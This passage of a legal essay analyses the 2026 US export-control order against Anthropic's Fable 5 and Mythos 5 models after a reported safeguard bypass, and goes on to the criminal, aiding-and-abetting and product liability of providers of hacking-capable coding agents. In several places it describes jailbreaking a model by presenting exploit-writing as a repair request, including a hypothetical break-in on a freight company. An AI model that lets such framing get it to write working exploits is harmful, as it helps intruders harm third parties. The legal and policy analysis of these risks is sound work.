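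Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar text, read Amazon's report after Anthropic sent it to her privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. By her account, nobody had used the bypass to discover an unknown flaw in software that people run. That conflicts with the press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, in which the bypass gave users access to the model's ability to find zero-days and write working exploits. Moussouris had seen the evidence, but she got it from the company under investigation. CyberScoop reports that a second researcher also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, so officials may have had more evidence than Amazon's report.

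### The researchers' letter and the case for speed

On 15 June, dozens of security specialists, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their argument that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good" compared with others that defenders use every day. The signatories also doubted whether the reported results counted as offensive, and said that Fable 5's safeguards were so sensitive that security staff had joked about them on the day of release.

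Moussouris acknowledged that most of the signatories had not read Amazon's report. Their daily work qualified them to compare the models' abilities, but they could not determine the scope of this bypass from that work.

Moussouris made the stronger claim that nobody can remove the ability without harming defence. The requests in the report worked because they were defensive. Defenders want an agent that can repair faulty code, explain why the repair is needed and test whether it holds. As with the file reader, such a test can also be the start of an attack, but a model that refuses to write it is worse at repair.

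Anthropic later trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so Moussouris was too pessimistic if she meant that no filter could stop it. She was right about the side effects, since Anthropic says the new filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure does not cover other ways of wording a repair request.

Defenders of the order can reply that officials had no time to settle such questions. A request for comments, or even a careful study of the bypass, would have taken weeks. The model had already been on sale for three days, and anyone who learned the technique could have used it at once. A successful attack on a hospital or a power company could not be undone, whereas Commerce could reverse the order if it proved too broad, as it later did.

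The need for speed is a fair defence of the first weekend, but a weaker defence of the next two weeks, when Fable 5 stayed off even though the two sides' technical staff were meeting. It also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5's users were already vetted and had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way round Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Officials may have worried about foreign organisations in the programme, but they could have restricted those organisations by name.

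The argument from speed also doesn't explain why the order covered only Anthropic's models. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict models of comparable ability. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that this led some people to suspect a political motive, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February after a contract dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public delight at the order added to the suspicion. No published evidence shows that the dispute caused the order, and Amazon's report had concerned only Anthropic's model. Still, Lutnick gave no reasons, so there was no stated standard for checking whether Commerce treated Anthropic like its competitors.

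### Emerging technology under section 4817

Lutnick cited as authority section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which deals with emerging technology, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which deals with foreign military intelligence.

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4817*, the president leads several agencies in identifying technologies essential to national security, and the process must include public notice and comment. The Commerce Secretary then sets controls on those technologies, and may begin with interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". This wording helps Commerce a good deal because Congress expressly approved the kind of letter that Lutnick sent, but it did so as a way of controlling technology that the agencies have already identified.

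Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, because is-informed letters do not require the sign-off from other departments that licences do (S&P Global, 2026). That may be a good answer for an ordinary letter about a shipment of chips, but it does not address section 4817, which has its own process, including notice and comment. Nobody could have completed that process for Fable 5 in three days. Commerce might have relied on an earlier finding about AI in general, but S&P Global reported none in its account of the hearing.

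Section 4817 also directs the Secretary, when choosing the level of control, to consider which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. The order applied the same rule to every foreigner, from a Canadian lawyer to a Russian intelligence officer, which suggests that Lutnick did not draw such distinctions.

The Secretary also may not use section 4817 to control anything protected by a named provision of the emergency powers statute, and that provision covers "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this protection as a limit on the Treasury's sanctions that the EAR lacks. The EAR does lack it in general, but the protection applies to controls made under section 4817. A challenger could therefore argue that Fable 5's answers are informational materials. The difficulty is that the provision protects material that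 already exists, and a model writes its answers on request.

### A military-intelligence rule for every foreigner

Section 744.22(b) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries under the strictest embargoes. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU or North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau.

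The rule also covers military-intelligence end uses, which it defines narrowly as building, running or maintaining items on the American munitions list, or closely related items, in support of a military-intelligence organisation. Breaking into a bank's network with a coding agent would not obviously qualify. But Commerce did not have to prove a military-intelligence end use, because the risk that the GRU would get the item is enough, whatever the GRU meant to do with it.

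Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide requirement regardless of country or use. Just Security similarly notes that BIS regularly sends is-informed letters about chips, but that these usually concern particular customers in China.

Commerce's best explanation for not limiting the ban to the listed countries is diversion, meaning that an item passes from a permitted user to a forbidden one. A military hacker could easily have evaded a narrower ban by disguising a Moscow address as a Canadian one. But the order as written did not cover American users, so the same hacker could disguise the address as an American one, or pay an American to send the requests and forward the answers. The nationality rule therefore excluded millions of harmless people without closing the easiest route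 for the people it targeted. Only the complete shutdown, which Commerce had not formally ordered, closed that route.

The rule's licensing policy fits just as badly. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for a customer like the GRU. Read literally, the policy would have applied the same presumption to an application for a Canadian programmer. On 26 June Lutnick avoided the problem by removing the licence requirement for chosen recipients instead of granting them licences.

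The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a narrower option. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) introduced the military-intelligence controls and also restricted what Americans themselves may do in connection with military-intelligence uses. Under that rule, a letter could have forbidden Anthropic to serve military-intelligence users in the listed countries, without Commerce having to show that serving them was an export. Anthropic would still have had to identify those users, which is hard, but other users abroad, such as a lawyer in Toronto, would have kept access.

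### Is using a model remotely an export?

Both of Lutnick's grounds apply only to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. Few lawyers would doubt that Anthropic had exported something if it sent the model's weights abroad or gave a foreign engineer in its own office access to them. But it is less clear that Anthropic exports anything to an ordinary user of Fable 5, who only exchanges text with its servers.

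Under *Export*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sending an item out of the United States in any manner is an export, while a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. Under BIS's *Release*, technology is released when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals the technology, or when people exchange the technology orally or in writing. Someone chatting with Fable 5 does not see its source code, design or weights. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item, or merely having potential access to it, is not necessarily a release.

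BIS had also answered three sets of questions about cloud computing. Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered companies that rent out computing power on which customers run their own programs. It concluded that the service is not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology, and that the provider need not ask customers their nationality. However, any unpublished technical instructions the provider sent for using the service would count as technology, and an American who knowingly helped a missile, chemical or biological weapons programme would need a licence even if they provided only a service.

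In 2011 BIS took the view that a cloud company makes no deemed export when its own foreign administrators work on systems that hold customers' controlled data, because the data belong to the customer and the company is not their exporter (summarised in Davis Wright Tremaine 2013). Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) said that this opinion, like its predecessor, produced "no clear victor". The opinion does little to help Anthropic's foreign employees, since the technology they work on is Anthropic's own.

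The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the closest opinion to the Fable 5 case, because it concerned finished software that customers used on an American server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software and therefore no need for a licence, even where foreign government users ran encryption programs that they could not have freely downloaded. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why a foreign lawyer may not use an unlisted model on an American server. However, BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

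A Harvard Law Review article expects Commerce to argue that access to a model might amount to handing it over, because a rival could reproduce the model's abilities by training on enough of its answers, a process called distillation. The article responds that engineers can, with a lot of work, recover something like a program's source code from its compiled form, or object code, yet the definition of a deemed export excludes object code. If that possibility does not make sharing a compiled program a release of its source code, the article argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a release of the model.

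The comparison works well for the French engineer in San Francisco but less well for the one in Paris, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export and the exclusion applies only to foreigners inside the United States. For users abroad, Anthropic would have to rely on the 2014 opinion. Distillation is in any case a weak reason to cut off every foreigner, because few users ask the massive number of questions it requires.

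Congress seems to have doubted that BIS had this power, since the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to grant it. Courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, so this would have been at most a supporting argument.

### The best argument for Commerce

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework "facially plausible" in an article published on 15 June, before the letter became public. His strongest reason is the theory that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. Sending an answer out of the country, or giving it to a foreigner in writing, fits the definitions much better than providing access to the model does.

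The cloud opinions do not really rebut this argument. In 2009 BIS considered a provider that supplied only the machine and could not see what its customers ran on it. The customers supplied the program and the data, and BIS warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. Anthropic's model writes the answer, so if the answer explains how to build a reliable attack on a foreign company's servers, the technology comes from Anthropic. BIS's 2014 remark about a possible export of technology leaves room for this case.

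Commerce then has to justify banning the model itself. It could say that nobody can sort dangerous answers from harmless ones before the model writes them, that Anthropic relied on its safeguards for this, and that Amazon had just shown that those safeguards failed. It could argue that, until Anthropic repaired them, the only way to prevent unlicensed exports of technology was to stop all foreign use. A Chinese state-sponsored group had already used Claude Code against foreign targets in 2025, so the risk of diversion was real.

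This is a respectable argument, but Lutnick's letter did not make it. The letter imposed a licence requirement on them and, as Mayer Brown notes, did not identify any controlled item that the models helped to develop. Harvard Law Review objects that answers nobody has requested yet are only potential access, which BIS had said is not a release. License Exception ACE would also allow most of the intrusion technology the model might explain to go to private users in friendly countries. The argument would justify controlling certain answers to certain recipients, or perhaps a short general halt while the company repaired a serious failure. The eighteen-day ban on all foreigners is much harder to defend, especially since the public evidence suggests that the safeguards had failed only in a minor way.

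Sanctions law would not have been easier for the government to use. The Treasury already restricts the supply of some cloud services to Russia, but the exemption for informational materials fully applies to its emergency powers. A separate order on foreign threats to American information technology was designed for imports, and officials using it must first decide which countries or persons are adversaries.

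### The Legion LegalTech suit

Anthropic had the clearest right to challenge the letter but did not sue. It had other reasons to want a quick settlement. Weeks earlier, it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation above $900 billion, and it was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

A customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, sued instead. It makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order directly affected it even though it was an American company. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act and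 the emergency powers statute, and of breaching the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. Legion also sought a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the ban while the case went on.

Legion dropped the suit once access returned, before any ruling. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The next challenger will also struggle to get a ruling, because Commerce can end a case by lifting an order after a few weeks, and a court will need most of that time just to hear the first motion.

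### The letter as a standing threat

Commerce still claims the power to issue such orders. Kessler told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" against developers who stay outside the voluntary testing scheme in the president's executive order of 2 June, and that the industry now knows this. R Street points out that the executive order rules out any mandatory licensing of new models, and that the letter of 12 June in effect imposed a licence requirement, with less procedure than the voluntary scheme. Developers deciding whether to volunteer now have to consider what happened to Anthropic.

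The episode showed that the threat works in practice. One letter cut off every user's access to two models within hours, without the government having to defend it in court. But the government could not use the letter to separate foreign users from American ones, and both sides had to negotiate an end to the episode without any published test for when a jailbreak justifies an order. No judge has decided whether a reply to a prompt is an export, whether section 4817 allows a letter before the agencies have identified the technology, or whether fear of a few intelligence services can justify a worldwide rule.

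BIS could reduce the doubt by publishing a rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, to specify the technical features that worry BIS, so that every developer would know which models the controls cover. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access concerns chips and leaves open whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server has received an export.

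## Laws that turn on what the toolmaker intended or knew

Export controls depend mostly on what a product is and where it goes. A criminal charge for supplying a hacking tool, or a lawsuit for helping a hacker, usually depends on what the supplier intended or knew. So one company can sell a model lawfully while someone else commits a crime by selling nearly the same model.

Three hypothetical suppliers differ in what they intend or know. A criminal seller downloads an open-weight model, trains away its refusals and rents it out on a hackers' forum as a tool for breaking into computer systems. An ordinary provider offers a general coding agent to the public with the usual safeguards, and knows that some of its many customers will misuse it. A warned provider is the same company after a bank's security team has sent it evidence that a particular account is using the agent to attack the bank.

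### Four offences

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, requires members to make supplying hacking tools a crime, though they may opt out of much of the article. Britain and Germany have such offences. The United States has no general offence of making hacking software, but it bans devices for secret wiretapping.

| Offence | What the tool must be | What the supplier must intend or know |
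|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | A device or program designed or adapted primarily for a computer offence | Direct intent that someone use it for one |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any program or data | Intent that someone use it in an offence or, when supplying it, belief that this is likely |
| German criminal code, section 202c | A program whose purpose is to break into, intercept, alter or sabotage data | Expects such an offence and accepts it |
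| US Code, title 18, section 2512 | A device whose design makes it primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications | Knows, or has reason to know, that the design does this |

### "Designed or adapted primarily"

According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters of Article 6 debated at length how to treat dual-use tools. They rejected covering only tools made exclusively or specifically for crime, because prosecutors would hardly ever be able to prove that a tool was made that way. They also rejected covering every tool and relying on the supplier's intent alone. They compromised on tools "designed or adapted primarily" for crime, which should exclude most dual-use devices, according to the report. Article 6 also exempts tools made for authorised testing.

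The ordinary provider is outside Article 6 because it didn't design its agent for committing crimes and doesn't want anyone to commit them. The bank's letter doesn't change the design, so the warned provider is also outside Article 6, even if it does nothing.

The criminal seller is harder to prosecute than he seems, because he changed the model only by removing its refusals, and a model without refusals has lawful customers. OpenAI, for example, sells vetted defenders a more permissive version for good reasons. The seller's model can also still translate a letter or fix a spreadsheet. An expert who examined only the weights might not be able to tell whether a criminal or a penetration-testing firm had made them, so the prosecution would need evidence of how he sold the model.

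### The German lecturer

Germany's constitutional court considered section 202c in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), two years after the offence came into force. The manager of a penetration-testing company, a computer science lecturer in Berlin and a Linux user had complained that the offence threatened what they did. The court declined to take up their complaints because, properly read, the offence did not cover any of the three complainants.

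The court mainly distinguished a program's purpose from what it is suitable for. It compared the law on counterfeiting, which legal commentators do not apply to a good colour copier just because it can copy banknotes. Section 202c covers a program only if its developer wrote or modified it in order to commit computer crimes. That intention must also show outwardly, either in the program itself or in marketing clearly aimed at illegal use. This requirement helps with the criminal seller, because his forum advertisement would be evidence of a purpose that is not evident from his model's weights.

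The lecturer gave his students security tools such as nmap, which hackers often use to gather information about a computer before attacking it. He assumed that a few students misused them, and people had told him of cases. He reminded the class that hacking was illegal, told the offenders to stop, and went on teaching. Section 202c still did not apply to him, because nothing suggested that the tools' developers had made them for crime.

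The lecturer is the closest equivalent to the warned provider in these cases, and the result favours the provider. A dual-use tool does not become a prohibited one when its supplier learns that some people misuse it. But the lecturer had apparently heard of misuse after it happened, whereas the bank's letter concerns an attack still under way. The provider also faces a risk beyond Section 202c, because German law separately punishes people who intentionally assist a crime, whatever tool they supply.

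The penetration tester's position was different because he had downloaded real malware from dubious forums. The court accepted that section 202c might cover those programs, but he was not preparing a crime because he meant to use them only on the systems of clients who had agreed. A tester could presumably buy the criminal seller's model legally for the same use, even though the seller was breaking the law by offering it.

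The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that programs don't have one clear purpose and that their purpose always depends on the situation in which someone uses them. The court's test deals with this objection for programs written in advance, but it works less well for programs an agent writes on request. If a thief has the agent write an exploit for one bank's login server, the exploit's criminal purpose is the thief's, and the agent's provider never formed any intention about it.

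### Britain's belief test

British law has no design test. Under section 3A, whose current text appears in *Computer misuse offences*, an "article" includes any program or data in electronic form. Both a coding agent and the maintainer's oversized picture file qualify. It is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to make or supply an article intending someone to use it in a hacking offence, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in such an offence.

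Read literally, the belief offence would make every sale of a coding agent criminal if the article is the agent as a whole, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can be all but certain that somebody will use its agent to break into something. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance points prosecutors away from that reading. They should ask whether the maker developed the article solely for a hacking offence, whether it is widely sold through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. Mere suspicion that someone might misuse it is not enough. These factors all favour the ordinary provider, but prosecutors could rewrite the guidance.

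The warned provider faces more legal risk here than under any of the other three offences. If it keeps serving the account after reading the bank's evidence, it is supplying a known customer who it believes will probably use what it supplies to commit a crime. The offence doesn't require the provider to want the crime. Its lawyers could argue that it supplies no article, because the agent never leaves its servers. The prosecution could answer that the exploit code sent back to the customer is data in electronic form, and a court would have to decide.

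The same wording also creates problems for people who publish exploits for defensive reasons. The guidance contrasts an article sent to a closed, vetted list of security professionals with one posted openly, and the maintainer who publishes the crashing file with the patch has posted it openly. In May 2026 the government promised to amend the Computer Misuse Act through its National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* calls for a clear statutory defence for good-faith security work. For now, researchers rely on official restraint. In The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform*, one researcher who had accessed a criminal's network recalls a senior police officer saying not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. A defence for researchers might not protect a company that supplies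 tools to strangers.

### The Marcus Hutchins case

In August 2017, FBI agents arrested Marcus Hutchins, the British security researcher who had helped stop WannaCry three months earlier, over malware he had written years before. Techdirt's *The Indictment Against Malware Researcher Marcus Hutchins Is Really Weird* (2017) relays the law professor Orin Kerr's question of whether creating and selling malware is a crime. No federal offence plainly covered it, so prosecutors combined several others. The *First Superseding Indictment* (2018), in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, had ten counts, including conspiracy to damage computers, helping others to hack them, and advertising and selling a wiretapping device under section 2512.

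Hutchins argued that the charges were legally unsound, but the judge rejected all his motions in February 2019. *MalwareTech’s Judge Seems More Sympathetic to Hutchins about the Intent of Prosecution*, a commentary on emptywheel, a blog that followed the case, expresses most concern about the ruling that software can be a "device" under the wiretap law. The judge also held that the indictment sufficiently alleged intent, which the government would have to prove at trial.

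The trial never happened, because Hutchins pleaded guilty to two counts. In his *Plea Agreement* (2019), he admitted helping to create the programs UPAS Kit and Kronos. Kronos stole banking details from victims' browsers and hid from antivirus software. A partner known as Vinny advertised and sold the programs, and the two shared the profits. Hutchins told an acquaintance that he expected about $100,000 a year but had made only $8,000 from five sales. He also gave Kronos to that acquaintance, whom he knew to be breaking into payment terminals and cash machines. The two counts carried maximum sentences of six and five years, but the judge sentenced him to time served and a year of supervised release (Associated Press, 2019).

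The case left Kerr's question partly open, since no jury considered whether writing the code was enough. It does show the kind of evidence prosecutors look for, which here included chat logs, a profit-sharing deal and a customer whom Hutchins knew to be a criminal. The conspiracy count required an agreement to break the law and one step towards it, which they could prove without tracing Kronos to a particular bank theft. The criminal seller would probably leave the same kind of evidence. The ordinary provider also takes subscription money from criminals, but its only agreement with them is its terms of service.

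Section 2512 would add little against general agents. It applies only if the supplier knows or has reason to know that a device's design makes it primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications, and no general agent fits that description. A warning about one account would not meet this requirement, which concerns the device's design. The offence also covers only interception, so it would not apply to a tool for encrypting a hospital's records for ransom.

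Advertising is the exception. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1060* says that promoting any device for secret interception is an offence, even if the device is not primarily useful for that. The criminal seller would commit this offence by advertising his model as a way to secretly read a spouse's messages, and so would an ordinary provider that made the same claim in its marketing.

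### Suing someone who helped

Victims of a break-in can rarely collect from the intruder, who may be anonymous or abroad, so they are likely to look for a solvent company that helped. They could argue that the agent was defective, which raises different questions. Otherwise, their claim is that the provider aided and abetted the intruder.

American courts often begin with *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) when deciding whether someone is liable in a civil case for assisting another person's wrongdoing. A woman had lived with a burglar for years and done the bookkeeping and typing for his sales of stolen goods. He killed a man during a burglary, and an appeals court held her liable for the death, although she was not there and had not planned it. The court found that she had been generally aware of her part in an illegal business and had knowingly and substantially assisted it.

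A hacking victim may not be able to use that rule under federal law. In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a statute allowing victims to sue a wrongdoer does not automatically let them sue the wrongdoer's helpers. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes conspiring to hack a crime, but it does not clearly let victims sue those who helped. A victim would probably add a state-law claim, because many state courts apply something close to the *Halberstam* test.

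The Supreme Court narrowed the idea of knowing, substantial help in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a terrorism law that expressly covers aiding and abetting. They argued that the companies had known for years that the group recruited on their sites, had removed too few of its accounts, and had recommended its posts to likely sympathisers. The court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and the companies had treated the group like any other users. The plaintiffs also could not connect the companies' services to the attack.

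Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the court rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers, again unanimously. Mexico said that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew sold to traffickers, and designed and marketed certain guns to appeal to cartels. The court noted that Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales the makers had assisted. It said that a manufacturer's failure to police its dealers more strictly was an omission, which seldom counts as aiding, and that the guns in question were also popular with law-abiding buyers.

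Both rulings protect the ordinary provider of a coding agent. Like the social networks and gun makers, it knows that some customers are criminals, and a victim who complains about its weak filters is alleging a failure to act. A lawyer for the victim would reply that an agent does far more than a social network. Twitter carried messages that terrorists wrote, whereas an agent may itself find the flaw, write the exploit and choose the next command. That difference is real and makes the help look substantial, but it doesn't show that the provider knew about the attack, which the plaintiff must also prove.

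### Cox v. Sony and 163,000 warnings

Cox, an internet service provider sued by the music industry, did have specific warnings. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) reports that Sony and other companies relied on more than 163,000 notices about customers sharing pirated music. They argued that Cox kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay their bills. A jury awarded $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new calculation of damages but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the piracy, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

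The Supreme Court reversed that finding on 25 March 2026. It held that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Plaintiffs can show this intent by proving that the provider encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Proving that the provider knew about infringing customers and kept serving them is not enough. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says the ruling upends decades of lower-court decisions that had accepted knowledge as sufficient.

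If judges applied the same test to hacking, the criminal seller would still be liable, because he tailored his service to break-ins and promoted it for them. The warned provider would not be liable, even if it had ignored the bank's letter. In *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, Knobbe Martens expects the decision to matter for generative AI services.

There are good reasons to doubt that *Cox* goes that far outside copyright. The justices agreed on the result, but AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that other forms of secondary liability should survive. Cox also only carried data and had no part in choosing or copying the songs, whereas an agent does some of the intruder's work. And cutting off a household's internet over a teenager's downloads does the whole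 household serious harm, while closing an account used to attack a bank harms few innocent people.

### Sugar and morphine

Two older conspiracy cases suggest how courts might treat a provider that has been warned about misuse. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that merchants who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers did not join the distillers' conspiracy just by making those sales. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than a normal practice could need. Federal officials had already warned the company that crooked doctors were using it as a source. The Court held that a jury could infer from the quantities, the company's sales methods and the restricted nature of the drug that the company meant to further the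 doctor's illegal trade.

In *Taamneh*, the court cited *Direct Sales* when it left room for claims against sellers of unusually dangerous goods, or against companies that provide a routine service in an unusual way. Most of what a coding agent does is closer to selling ordinary goods such as sugar, but supplying a working exploit for a bank's server is closer to selling a restricted drug such as morphine, particularly if the customer has named the bank.

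A single unanswered letter would probably not make the provider liable in an American court. Companies receive mistaken and malicious complaints, and even the many notices Cox received did not prove that it wanted the piracy. The risk would grow if the provider confirmed the bank's complaint from its own logs and then did more for the customer than leave the account open. Raising the customer's usage limits, assigning it a support engineer or loosening the filters on its account would all suggest that the provider had made the customer's project partly its own. The victim could also point to a specific attack, which Mexico could not.

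### NSO Group ran the attacks

WhatsApp's case against NSO Group did not depend on these rules about helpers. NSO is an Israeli company that makes the spyware Pegasus and sells it to governments. WhatsApp sued in 2019 after someone used an unknown flaw in its service to deliver Pegasus to about 1,400 users. According to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), WhatsApp claimed that NSO itself had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a similar California law and WhatsApp's terms of service through its role in developing and deploying the spyware. NSO's customers chose whom to spy on, but NSO had built the attack specifically for WhatsApp's systems and helped run it.

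The judge ruled for WhatsApp in December 2024. A jury then awarded about $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages, according to SecurityWeek (2025). In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive award to $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. NSO had argued that such a ban could put it out of business, and the ban may well cost it more than the damages because it sells intrusions. The judge refused to suspend the ban during the appeal, finding among other things that NSO was unlikely to win. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) puts the final judgment at $4,447,190. NSO was still asking the appeals court to overturn the rulings in August 2026, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware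 litigation* (2026).

The provider of a remotely accessed agent resembles NSO in one respect, because the program that writes the attack also runs on its servers. But NSO knew that each use of Pegasus was an intrusion, because it sold Pegasus for that purpose. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to intentional access without permission, and the ordinary provider neither knows which systems its customers are attacking nor intends the attacks. The criminal seller would be more like NSO if he also maintained the exploits and launched them for his customers.

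### Does monitoring raise a provider's exposure?

If knowledge creates legal risk, a provider might prefer not to monitor its users, but most kinds of knowledge it would gain from monitoring wouldn't expose it to liability. A provider that knows 0.1% of its accounts look suspicious knows roughly what the gun makers knew. An automatic flag on one account is usually only a suspicion, which British prosecutors don't treat as belief. The risk begins when someone at the company reviews the account, concludes that it is being used to attack someone, and leaves it open.

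A company can't fully protect itself by avoiding knowledge of wrongdoing. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated deliberate blindness as knowledge when someone believes wrongdoing is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who orders staff to stop reading reports about a particular account would meet that test, but a company that never built a monitoring system probably would not. The Council of Europe's report says that a service provider need not monitor to avoid criminal liability, though that passage concerns child sexual abuse material, not hacking tools.

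The provider can usually end the risk by closing the account, and its logs then become evidence that it did not want the attack to succeed, but two situations are harder. First, a company whose reviewers confirm more bad accounts than its staff can close builds up a written record of bad customers it knew about and kept serving, while a rival that confirms nothing has no such record. Second, a provider might leave an attacker's account open for a few days to identify accomplices and warn victims. American courts would be unlikely to treat that as wanting the crime to succeed. Under the British belief offence, however, the company would be supplying someone it believed to be a hacker, and it would have to rely on prosecutors to decide that charging it was not in the public interest.

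Monitoring therefore adds some legal risk for a provider that is slow to act on what it finds, but very little for one that acts promptly. The problem hardly arises for open-weight models. The developer may learn from a news report that a gang is using its model, but by then the gang already has a copy, and no later decision by the developer counts as supplying that copy. Laws against knowingly helping criminals have little effect on the developer unless it goes on to support the gang directly, by fixing the model for them or answering their questions.

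## Product liability for the agent's maker

A company that suffers a break-in will rarely win a claim that an ordinary provider helped the intruder, because the provider knew nothing about the attack. Product liability does not require such knowledge. A company that sells a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, however good its intentions.

Suppose an attacker with little skill subscribes to a general coding agent, gets past its safeguards by presenting the job as a repair, and has it write a working exploit for a freight company's login server. The attacker copies the customer list, deletes the delivery records and demands a ransom. The police never find out who did it, so the company sues the agent's provider. To win, the company has to show that the agent is a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the break-in, and that the law compensates this kind of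 loss.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Judges borrow heavily from the Restatements, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a textbook chapter, reprints the main passages. Under the 1965 Restatement, a commercial seller is strictly liable for physical harm that an unreasonably dangerous, defective product does to its user or the user's property, even if the seller "exercised all possible care". Some courts later extended this rule to bystanders, as Florida's supreme court did in 1976. The freight company needs that extension because it never used the agent.

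The 1998 Restatement sorts defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, like a truck that leaves the factory with a loose bolt. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and omitting that design made the product "not reasonably safe". It has a warning defect when the seller did not give reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced those risks.

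A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that the company's conduct was careless. According to Lawfare, a company has a duty to take reasonable care not to harm the person or property of anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) cites a well-known but disputed formula, P × L > B, under which a company is negligent if the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L) exceeds the burden of preventing it (B).

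*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that courts have moved from strict liability towards negligence for design and warning defects, but still hold makers liable for manufacturing defects without proof of fault. Keating, in *Is The Third Restatement of Design Defect A Defective Product?*, objects that the 1998 Restatement presented the negligence standard for design defects as settled law when the courts were deeply divided. Many courts judged a design by how safe consumers expected the product to be.

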